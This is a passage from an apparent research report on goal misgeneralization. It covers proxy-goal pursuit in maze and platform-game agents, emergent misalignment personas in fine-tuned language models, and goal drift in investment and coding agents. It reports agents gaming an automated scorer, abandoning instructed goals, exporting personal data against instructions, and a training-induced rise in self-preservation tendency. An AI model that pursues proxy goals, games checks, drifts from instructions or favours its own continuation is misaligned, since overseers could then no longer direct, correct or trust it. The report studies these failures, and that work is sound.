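In their present form, the experiments by Hägele and colleagues can hardly detect competent pursuit of a proxy goal. The science questions have fixed correct answers, and software repairs either pass their tests or don't. Neither task involves a rival goal that matched the intended one in training but calls for different behavior in the evaluation, so a model could not show competent proxy pursuit even if it were prone to it. The safety questions come closest, because a model could consistently give answers that favor its own survival. But they record what a model says it would do, and the results there were noisier. Sonnet 4 switched its answer to one question about being disconnected on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

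They also set a limit on their own conclusion. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = (behavior's average departure from the training objective) + (training objective's departure from the intended one)

They expect the first part to vanish, along with the variance, as models become more capable. They worry that the second part would then dominate wherever designers specify the objective badly. The reward in Marklund and colleagues' example, which treats means as ends, would be such a case. Hägele and colleagues believe their tests contained little misspecification.

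The expectation about the first part can be relied on only in situations that training covers. In the corridor, the training objective is exactly what the designers intend, but *go right* already satisfies it on the training levels, so more training on those levels wouldn't stop the policy from departing from the objective when the coin moves. Competent proxy pursuit consists of this error, and a benchmark can't detect it without levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended objective.

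We could apply the measure to distinguishing levels, such as one where the agent starts in cell 5, the coin is in cell 2, and the agent acts for ten steps or until it reaches the coin. The error is the agent's final squared distance from the coin. *Go right* always ends in cell 10, with an error of 64 and an error-incoherence of 0. The random walker's average error is 15.7, of which 7.3 is variance, so it scores 0.46. The measure separates these two failures as intended. But the agent that shuffles between cells 5 and 6 always ends in cell 5, with an error of 9, and it also scores 0. Consistency over repeated attempts is therefore not enough to identify a goal, and we would still have to ask, as Orseau and colleagues do, whether a goal explains the path better than a simple rule.

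## Which behavior training selects

Training in the original corridor allows *go to the coin*, *go right* and *right-or-random*, but a real learner ends up with only one of them. Which one depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency to learn some solutions over others that are equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues left this bias out of their first theorem, but predicting competent proxy pursuit, rather than only allowing for it, requires some account of it.

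### Two conditions and a preference

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that they consider necessary for competent proxy pursuit:

- training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that hold up in new situations;
- some proxy goes along with the intended reward in training and comes apart from it later.

Without the first condition, varied training levels, they expect the agent to memorize short sequences of actions that work only in the training levels. An agent trained on only one maze can learn "up, up, left, up" without learning how to get around walls, and it will probably get stuck in a second maze. The second condition follows from the agent's good training score, since whatever it pursues must have earned reward in training.

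The variety needed to meet the first condition depends on the skill. An agent could learn *go right* from a single starting cell because it is one action repeated, but mazes and platform games require much more variety.

Langosco and colleagues call both conditions weak, because almost every real problem requires varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Even together, the conditions don't make an agent pursue the proxy. That depends mostly on inductive bias, which they expect to favor proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features, as "the right-hand end" arguably does compared with "the coin, wherever it is", or because it is denser, meaning that it gives the learner feedback more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having more descendants and produced people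 who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy reward, so a proxy can be a good choice for a limited learner as long as the environment stays the same.

The keys-and-chests game has a denser proxy, collecting keys. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and spends one on each chest it opens, and it earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the supply of keys limited the reward, and each new key was worth about one chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to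 reach the keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen to show what the agent is carrying. Someone who saw only those episodes would probably report that the agent had got stuck.

"Simpler" has to mean simpler for the network, and people are bad at guessing what that is. For example, an agent trained on a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the software shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels on a side before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, but the first agent they trained still preferred the gem, so visibility can't have been the whole explanation. A person who saw the task as "find the yellow line" would not have considered the shrunken pictures or the image's color channels.

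### States the learner never saw

Suppose the corridor agent stores a separate number for each of the 110 states, and each number starts at a value that makes left and right equally likely. Training changes ten of the numbers, so the agent still moves at random in the other 100 states, which makes it exactly *right-or-random*.

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so training it in ten states also changes what it does in the other 100. If its output doesn't depend on the coin's position, a network that learns to step right in those ten states also steps right in all the others, which is the policy *go right*.

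Whether the output comes to depend on the coin's position is a matter of how easily the learner can use that information. A learner with two parameters, invented for this report, is enough to show this. It computes

z = w₀ + w₁ · s · d

and steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Here d is +1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and s is the strength with which this signal reaches the learner. The parameter w₀ is a general habit of stepping right. Both parameters start at 0.

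In training, d is always +1. Raising z by gradient steps therefore changes w₁ by s times as much as w₀, and training ends with w₁ = s·w₀. That gives

- coin on the right: z = w₀(1 + s²)
- coin on the left: z = w₀(1 − s²)

The table covers the case where training stops when z reaches 4 in the training states, so the agent steps right in those states 98% of the time.

| Signal strength s | Steps right in training | Steps right when the coin is on the left | Return, agent at 5 and coin at 2 |
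|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 92% | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 60% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 98% | 8% | 0.77 |

All four learners behave identically in training. With a weak signal the learner becomes *go right*, and with a strong one it becomes *go to the coin*. It moves at random only when the habit and the signal balance, and nearly at random only close to that point. More training of the same kind also makes its behavior less random. If the learner with s = 0.9 trains until z is 8, which takes much longer, it steps right 70% of the time instead of 60% when the coin is on the left.

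In this model, shared parameters usually produce directed behavior, and the relative strength of the cues determines the direction. When the target and a landmark were in different places, the tracking agent from the section on linear models went to a point between them. This learner has to choose one of two steps, so it is indecisive when the cues are evenly balanced.

The order of learning would matter too. If an agent already stepped right reliably before the coin's signal became available, it would gain almost nothing from the signal, so w₁ would hardly grow. Brown and Young connect a similar effect in their maze agents to *gradient starvation*, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others.

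### Trading regret against complexity

Real networks have millions of parameters, and nobody can list their features and signal strengths. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) takes a more general approach by extending *singular learning theory* to reinforcement learning. Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how Bayesian learning behaves in models such as neural networks.

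Their idealized learner doesn't settle on one setting of its parameters. After n episodes, it gives every setting w a weight proportional to

(prior weight of w) × e^(−n × estimated regret of w)

A large region of fairly good settings can therefore outweigh a tiny region of excellent ones.

After n episodes, settings near a solution with regret G have lost much of their weight if their regret exceeds G by more than about 1/n. How much weight the neighborhood keeps therefore depends on the share of its settings within that margin, which shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, which Elliott and colleagues use as their measure of complexity. If one parameter must have an exact value and regret grows with the square of its error, λ is ½. A parameter that can take any value without affecting regret adds nothing to λ. A solution is simple in this sense if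 most of its parameters can vary without raising regret.

The whole region then has a weight of about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the *free energy*,

F = nG + λ log n

and the learner concentrates on the region where F is lowest. The first term grows faster than the second, so with enough data the solution with lower regret wins. With less data, a simpler solution with higher regret can win. Suppose the simpler solution's regret is higher by δG and its λ is lower by δλ. The learner switches to the better solution at the number of episodes n* for which

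n* / log n* = δλ / δG

Suppose δλ is 200, about the size of a difference that Elliott and colleagues measured. In the corridor where 1% of training episodes put the coin outside cell 10, *go right* loses 0.0041 per episode compared with *go to the coin*, so the formula predicts a switch after about 650,000 episodes. If 10% of the episodes put the coin elsewhere, the switch comes after about 53,000. If none do, δG is 0 and the learner never switches. Instead, it increasingly favors the simpler solution as n grows, because λ log n is the only difference left. The value of δλ comes from a different environment, so these numbers only illustrate how strongly the result depends on rare episodes.

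### A mouse in an empty grid

Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training follows the same order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They used a simplified version of the maze in which a mouse looks for cheese and the proxy goal is reaching the top-left corner. The grid has 11 by 11 open cells and no inner walls, so it has only 14,520 states and regret can be calculated exactly. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the other 60%. They trained a deep network with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them.

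The network began by moving at random. It then typically stayed with one policy for a long time, changed quickly to another, and stayed with that. The estimates of λ for each stage come from 25 runs that differed only in the random seed.

| Stage | Behavior | Average λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps up or left with equal chances, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it can | 126 | 47 |
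| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

All three stages were detected in 23 of the 25 runs. At each transition between stages, regret dropped sharply while the estimate of λ jumped, a pattern called "opposing staircases". Occasionally a run passed through another policy, which was optimal only when the mouse was on one particular side of the cheese.

An agent whose training had stopped in stage 2 would have been a capable corner-seeker, but more of the same training would have made it a cheese-seeker. Elliott and colleagues contrast this with the usual assumption that a half-trained agent is a rougher version of the finished one. Runs skipped stage 2 when later rewards counted for almost as much as early ones (a discount of 0.99) and the cheese was in a random cell in 60% or 70% of the episodes.

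λ and regret are distinct quantities, although one rises as the other falls. Elliott and colleagues found that the averages for the three stages do not lie on a straight line (p ≈ 0.0001). In stage 3, the estimate of λ also declined gradually while the behavior hardly changed. So λ describes a particular setting of the parameters, and the same behavior can have a simpler or more complicated implementation.

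The theory describes a learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas the experiment used gradient descent, which moves a single setting step by step. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relation between the two an open problem. The free energy formula also requires that no episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting point, which rules out most environments where chance affects the return. For a solution that is only locally optimal, such as corner-seeking in this experiment, a further condition on the variance of the regret estimates must be verified case by case.

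### Simple over complex, or proxy over random?

This theory predicts that simple solutions come before complex ones. It predicts *go right* rather than *right-or-random* only if *go right* is simpler, which would have to be shown separately.

When the coin is always in cell 10, *go right* and *right-or-random* both have zero regret in training, so selection between them would have to come from a difference in λ. If the agent stores a separate number for each state, there is no difference. The 100 numbers for unseen states don't affect training regret, so the two policies lie in the same flat region and have the same λ. In the unseen states, the idealized learner keeps its prior. If that prior treats left and right alike, the learner has no tendency to go right there, however long it trains. The free energy formula therefore doesn't predict competent pursuit of a proxy by itself. The prediction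 also requires parameters to be shared across states.

*Go right* is plausibly simpler for a network because it can ignore the coin, whereas *right-or-random* has to detect that the coin is not in cell 10 and change its behavior. The grid experiment fits this argument. Even in stage 1, the mouse ignores the cheese and ends up in the top-left corner unless it meets the cheese on the way, though it wastes steps against the walls. But the three stages for which Elliott and colleagues report λ don't include a policy that goes to the corner when the cheese is there and moves randomly otherwise, so their numbers don't rank the proxy against the random alternative.

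In a related comparison, they estimated λ again using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker are both perfect. The estimate often still spiked or changed direction when a run went from one policy to the other, even though both have the same regret on those levels. A clean result would have shown which of the two competent policies is simpler, but these estimates varied much more within and between runs than the original ones.

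The two-parameter learner shows that shared parameters don't guarantee competent pursuit of one goal, because it shares parameters and still moves nearly at random when two cues are about equally strong. Several of the trained maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied also had no preference between the yellow gem and the red line, but they still walked efficiently to one or the other. This is presumably because a network that commits to a path after the first few steps doesn't have to choose again at each step.

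### How many exceptions it takes

Both the formula and the two-parameter learner suggest that a proxy persists as long as training rarely penalizes it. Experiments have measured roughly how rare the penalties must be.

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels from a suite of games designed so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing. The levels varied in almost every respect except the coin's position at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often in the test levels, and increasing that share reduced this behavior further. Training on so many levels gave the agents robust skills, but only the levels with a displaced coin contained any information about whether to pursue the coin or the end of the level.

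The same researchers also tested an imperfect proxy in a maze with cheese. When they trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, it ignored the cheese in new mazes and went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at that corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. The free energy formula may explain this. When the cheese is only a few cells from the corner, going to the corner first is a short detour, so the proxy's extra regret stays small even if every episode adds a little.

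Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels over a much wider range, from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They used three grid worlds:

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
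| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Ordinary levels put the cheese in the corner in the first world and on the dish in the second, and distinguishing levels put it elsewhere. In the third world, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. "Ordinary training" drew levels at random from a fixed mixture, a method called *domain randomization*.

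Below these shares, the agents did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they did badly but earned a high *proxy* return. This is better evidence of competence than the CoinRun counts, because here the researchers measured the skill and the wrong goal on the same levels.

The thresholds are also well above zero. In two of the three worlds, training didn't find the intended goal even when one level in a hundred distinguished it from the proxy. Theorem 1 of the same paper had left open the possibility that a few such levels would be enough in real training.

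The dish may need so many fewer exceptions than the corner because pursuing it saves little complexity compared with pursuing the cheese. An agent has to find an object in the maze in either case, whereas the corner is always in the same place. In the free energy formula, if the amount of training and the loss per distinguishing level stay the same, the share of exceptions at which the learner switches is proportional to δλ, the difference in complexity. A tenfold lower threshold would then mean a tenfold smaller difference in complexity. This is only a guess from the formula, and other differences between the worlds could explain the result. Training for much longer made the agents in the dish world slightly more robust, as the formula would predict.

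### Training on the levels with the most regret

A designer who can't change a learner's preferences can still choose what it trains on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that approximate their minimax regret criterion by searching for levels where the current agent has high regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods should find such levels and train the agent on them more often.

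The first method, *prioritized level replay*, keeps a store of levels. It alternates between sampling new levels, to check whether their regret is high enough to store them, and training the agent on stored levels. The second, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the variants with high regret. To calculate regret, both methods need an estimate of the best possible return on a level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. The other calculates the true maximum, which is feasible in small grid worlds but not in most real applications.

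In the corner world, all of these methods produced cheese-seekers when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the exact calculation worked in all three worlds at every positive share the researchers tried. Even with a share of zero, ACCEL could succeed if its random changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

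In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with the first estimator did worse than ordinary training. In a level with ten keys and only three chests, an agent rarely earns a high return by chance, so its best return so far understates what the level offers, and the estimated regret is low. ACCEL then fills its store with the wrong levels. This failure resembles the problem ACCEL is supposed to solve, because a search that relies on the agent's past successes will tend to miss levels where the agent has never done what the designers wanted.

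The share of distinguishing levels in the *nominal* training mixture may be a poor guide to how often an agent trained on them, and so a poor predictor of failure. Two agents with the same nominal mixture can end up with different goals because one training method returned to the rare levels and the other didn't.

### What the experiments hold fixed

Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function. In their experiments, the dynamics stay the same between training and testing. The CoinRun test levels have the same controls, obstacles and enemies as the training levels, and only the coin has moved. The mazes come from the same generator, with the cheese somewhere else or with different objects to choose from. In the keys-and-chests environment, only the ratio of keys to chests changes. Abdel Sadek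 and colleagues also keep the rules of movement the same, as do Elliott and colleagues.

These designs are good for showing that competent proxy pursuit happens. But like the mazes of Brown and Young, they heavily favor it, because the agent's skills still work in the test. We therefore can't infer from the high rates of proxy pursuit how often a system would fail competently after a change that nobody chose in order to show such failures, such as moving a robot to a building with different floors, different lighting and a different task.

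Even small changes in what an agent sees can make it less skilled, as the blue test line did for some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained. When they offered a choice between a red and a green line on a black background, the agents that preferred red had lost some skill, while those that preferred green had not. They suspect that the colors of the maze walls or the mouse contributed to this difference. A single change of color moved some agents toward a different goal and made others less competent.

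A fair experiment comparing the two failures would move the coin in some test levels and leave it in place in others, and in each group make the floor increasingly slippery or the picture increasingly distorted. For every combination, the researchers would record the intended return, the proxy return and the path length. The tracking agent and the planner both suggest that proxy pursuit survives moderate changes in the dynamics and gives way to incoherent failure beyond some point. Neither model predicts where that point lies for a trained network, but an agent that has practiced on slippery floors would presumably reach it later than one that has not.

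## What large language models do off-distribution

The small models predict competent proxy pursuit when the agent's skills survive the shift, the agent has learned a proxy that stays the same across situations, and the shift changes what the agent should do without changing how its actions work. The maze and platform-game experiments largely met these conditions by design.

Unlike a maze agent, a large language model is trained in several stages. *Pre-training* teaches it to predict an enormous variety of text, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers or researchers can then *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. Much of its off-distribution behavior may therefore have been learned before the latest stage.

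### A network as a mixture of policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, turn this idea into a formal model. They treat a language model as if it contained several complete policies and picked one at random for each prompt:

π(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + w₂ π₂(y | x) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the weights w₁, w₂, … add up to 1. A policy may behave well on one kind of prompt and badly on another. The key assumption is that reinforcement learning changes only the weights, not the policies. Training then suppresses every policy that earns less reward than the best one, but it does not affect how the surviving policies respond to prompts it never includes.

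Each weight depends on a number ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^(ηᵢ). Gradient steps change ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the average training reward of policy i and R is the average over the whole mixture. Because wᵢ is a factor in this rate, a policy with a large weight gains faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two policies are both the best available in training, any initial lead of one over the other grows.

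Suppose a network for the original corridor starts as a mix of 40% *go right*, 20% *go to the coin*, 10% *right-or-random* and 30% a policy that moves at random everywhere. The first three earn the same training reward. By the time the fourth has fallen to about 1%, *go right* has risen to 80%, while *go to the coin* has fallen to 13% and *right-or-random* to 5%.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the weight finally divides among equally good policies, but in this case *go right* ends up with all of it. The rates above add up to zero, so the sum of the η's never changes. As the η of the bad policy falls without limit, some other η must rise without limit, and it belongs to the policy that started with the lead, *go right*.

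If *right-or-random* had started with the 40%, it would have ended up the most likely policy instead. The mixture model therefore favors neither failure by itself. Its prediction depends on which of the policies that pass training was most likely at the start.

### Training on one label, failing on another

To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to imitate two characters. Each prompt was a multiple-choice science question labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. Every response began with the character's name, and after this stage the model used each name about half the time.

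The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only. They rewarded correct answers and ignored the names. The network almost always became Alice, and its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%. Under label B, its accuracy on the same questions fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B had the opposite effect. (Accuracy under label A might have been expected to double along with Alice's share. It did in a preliminary rerun that sampled answers at random according to their probabilities, where the main tests always took the likeliest answer.)

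| Version of the experiment | Accuracy on the kind of prompt trained | Accuracy on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, labels A and B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, labels A and B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Gives a wrong letter instead of refusing | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| No labels, science questions against reading questions | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Characters differ only in the language of their reasoning | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

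In the version with wrong letters, the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one, which requires working out the correct answer first. If a network that would otherwise answer 65% of questions correctly moved every answer on by one letter, it would land on the right letter by accident in about a third of the other 35%, or 12% of all questions. The observed accuracy of 15% is close to this, which suggests that the network kept its skill and used it to answer wrongly.

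In the last version, one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Rewarding only the final answer under label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95%. Training had selected a whole way of behaving, including the reasoning language, which it never rewarded.

Another test replaced the labels with years. Three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 character dominant, and further training on 2026 made the 2026 character dominant, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who kept retraining on recent tasks would see success each time but learn nothing about how the model would do on the next year's tasks.

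These experiments show that a model can succeed in training and still misbehave competently elsewhere. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers built the misbehavior into a setup they call deliberately simple and artificial. They also leave open whether ordinary language models contain ready-made policies that training can promote, though work on *emergent misalignment* gives some evidence that they do.

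### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it respond harmfully to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course (recounted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). The models seem to have generalized from what the examples implied about their author's intentions. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that cheating on coding tasks during realistic reinforcement learning can also lead to broader misbehavior.

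Training examples of bad medical advice fit both "give bad medical advice" and "be a harmful character", just as the corridor fits both *go to the coin* and *go right*. Which one the model learns depends on inductive bias. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the optimizer. The same group found that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same internal change.

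Part of that change comes from patterns that exist in the model before fine-tuning. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and a *direction* is a particular pattern in them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data share a small set of directions already present in the original model. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased broad misalignment, as one would expect if varied training favors a general solution.

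Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused up to 62% of an aligned model's responses to be misaligned, and adjusting these features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the mixture model quite well, since pre-training supplies the character and fine-tuning gives it more weight.

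But a character is not necessarily a goal. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how consistent the character is by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six narrow datasets, asking each version 350 questions, and having another model rate how harmful the answers were. The paper also gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

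Versions trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, even though they also gave harmful answers. The insecure-code version recognized its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own very harmful ones only 14% of the time. A single malicious persona that shaped both behavior and self-description would not produce this split.

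The harmful behavior was also intermittent. When Weckauff and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, 65% to 97% of questions got at least one harmful answer, depending on the version. For every version, this share was higher than with one answer per question. A share of 90% could arise even if only about one answer in five were harmful. An agent that pursued a goal this irregularly over a long task would often work against itself.

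The result therefore looks most like a changed persona, with some noise in how often it appears. It doesn't look much like coherent pursuit of another goal, but the tests could hardly have detected that, because they were separate questions with nothing to pursue from one answer to the next. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that some models behave badly only when a prompt resembles their training examples, which ordinary evaluations miss.

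### How predictable the side effects are

If fine-tuning mostly selects among existing characters, its side effects should be predictable from which traits tend to occur together. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as agreeableness, risk-taking, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests.

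They tried to strengthen one trait at a time in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it without post-training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods, though not every method on every model:

- instructions in the system prompt;
- eight examples in the prompt;
- fine-tuning on 50 examples;
- reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward.

A language model scored all responses from 0 to 100. For each trained trait, the researchers measured how much the other 23 traits had changed, which they call *spillover*. They measure it in standard deviations, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale. The distribution shift is from questions about the trained trait to questions about other traits. The format stayed the same, with one short answer to each question.

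Other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the trained one. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the actual spillover from fine-tuning. The correlation is 1 if a method puts all the changes in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
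| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average change when training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts of its own changes | about 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of training the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

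The correlation of 0.71 rules out pure noise, since models from two different families changed in similar ways. But predicting one model's changes from another's explains only about half of the variation in rank, and it requires running the experiment on the other model first. Forecasts from theory or intuition were much weaker. Training a model to be cooperative raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and its punitiveness by 0.62, the opposite of what human psychology suggests. Training it to claim sentience raised its tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10.

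The third row of the table is the hardest to explain in terms of goals, because its prediction does not depend on which trait the researchers trained. Hunter and colleagues call this general change *drift*. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model toward its version without post-training, and it had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the versions with and without post-training. Fine-tuning may therefore partly undo post-training regardless of what it teaches, so the effects of earlier training become visible, as they did in Brown and Young's maze agents.

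Hunter and colleagues conclude that the *persona selection model*, Anthropic's theory that post-training selects among characters learned in pre-training, points in the right direction but is far from complete. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait had such different side effects.

The study ran each combination of trait, method and model once, so comparing models is the only way to tell a stable side effect from an accident of one run. A second judge largely agreed with the first. But the first judge discarded answers that gave no evidence about a trait, and the study didn't measure skill separately. If a model had begun to ramble, the analysis would probably have dropped many of its answers instead of counting the model as an incoherent failure.

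### Drifting from an assigned goal

Short answers can't show whether a model keeps to one goal, so we need evidence from longer tasks. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its instructed goal over the course of a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that all the agents they tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long task under pressure from a competing goal.

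Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. An agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. The researchers then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them take over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

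For a fully invested fund, the drift score equals the share of money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. In another test, the instructions told the agent to minimize emissions at first and then maximize profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, several models put all new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones. If $60 of a $100 fund is in the wrong stocks and the agent puts $20 of new money into the right ones, its drift score is still 0.5, although every purchase since the switch has been correct. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered money already invested, but it looks more like an unfinished task than pursuit of another goal.

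In a third test, researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make the goal minimizing emissions. Almost every run followed one goal or the other perfectly. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal. These models pursued the wrong goal coherently, but they had picked it up earlier in the conversation rather than learning it as a proxy in training. Similar experiments in a simulated emergency room produced less drift, so the effect also depends on the task.

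Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, come closest to finding a preference that models bring from training. Their agents handled 12 programming requests in a row under an instruction that favored one value over another, such as speed over security, while the code contained comments with arguments against the instruction. GPT-5 mini at first followed an instruction to skip a security check for speed, but by the ninth request it was breaking the instruction in every run. Across the tests, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up instructions that went against security or privacy much more readily than instructions that favored them. In one test, though, Grok Code Fast 1 exported personal data in response to such comments, despite an instruction to anonymize.

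Some agents also broke the instruction to favor convenience over security when no comments opposed it. A second model, used to detect deliberate violations, found none in those runs, so Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction. The same measure may therefore have counted incoherent failures in one condition and purposeful departures in another. Developers also presumably wanted agents to prefer security, so that preference is a poor example of a proxy, even where it overrides an instruction.

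In 2026, agents under test also acted competently outside the scope their developers had authorized. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in one such case the agents, many of which had impossible tasks, were trying to get a passing score from an automated scorer. They may have been responding to how the task was scored rather than pursuing a proxy learned in training, because a passing score was the test's measure of success. Training could also produce a general habit of seeking high scores, but METR didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, and this case alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

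### Which of the three conditions hold

The best-supported prediction is that skill stays intact off-distribution. The networks trained by Barzdukas and colleagues answered the same questions correctly under one label and wrongly or not at all under another, and agents that departed from their instructions usually did something orderly instead. The main exceptions are the investment agents that identified the right goal but didn't carry it out. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer, which counts against assuming that skill survives long tasks.

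In most of these experiments, the shift affects only the goal because researchers designed it that way, changing a label, a comment or a topic without changing the difficulty of the task. Shifts in ordinary use may often have the same effect, since pre-training is so broad that a new situation is less likely to exceed a language model's skills than a new maze is to exceed a maze agent's. But these studies did not measure how often this happens.

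The idea that language models pursue a stable proxy goal off-distribution has the least support. The harmful characters appear in only some answers, and they describe themselves differently depending on the dataset that produced them. Goal drift depends on the wording of the instructions and on whose work the agent inherits. Coding agents' preference for security is the best candidate for a stable proxy, but the evidence for it comes from three models and a few small codebases. The formal models that predict competent proxy pursuit assume that an agent makes all its choices according to one fixed reward function. The evidence so far on language models fits a set of characters and habits better than a single reward function, and context strongly influences which of them appears.

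## The claim that capabilities generalize further than goals

Soares's 2022 claim goes well beyond what the small models predict. He expects that some AI system will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, without explicit training for its most skilled feats, and that its alignment will fail at the same moment. Like Langosco and colleagues, he compares AI training with human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their descendants can now reason about reproduction, but they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, and they invented condoms.

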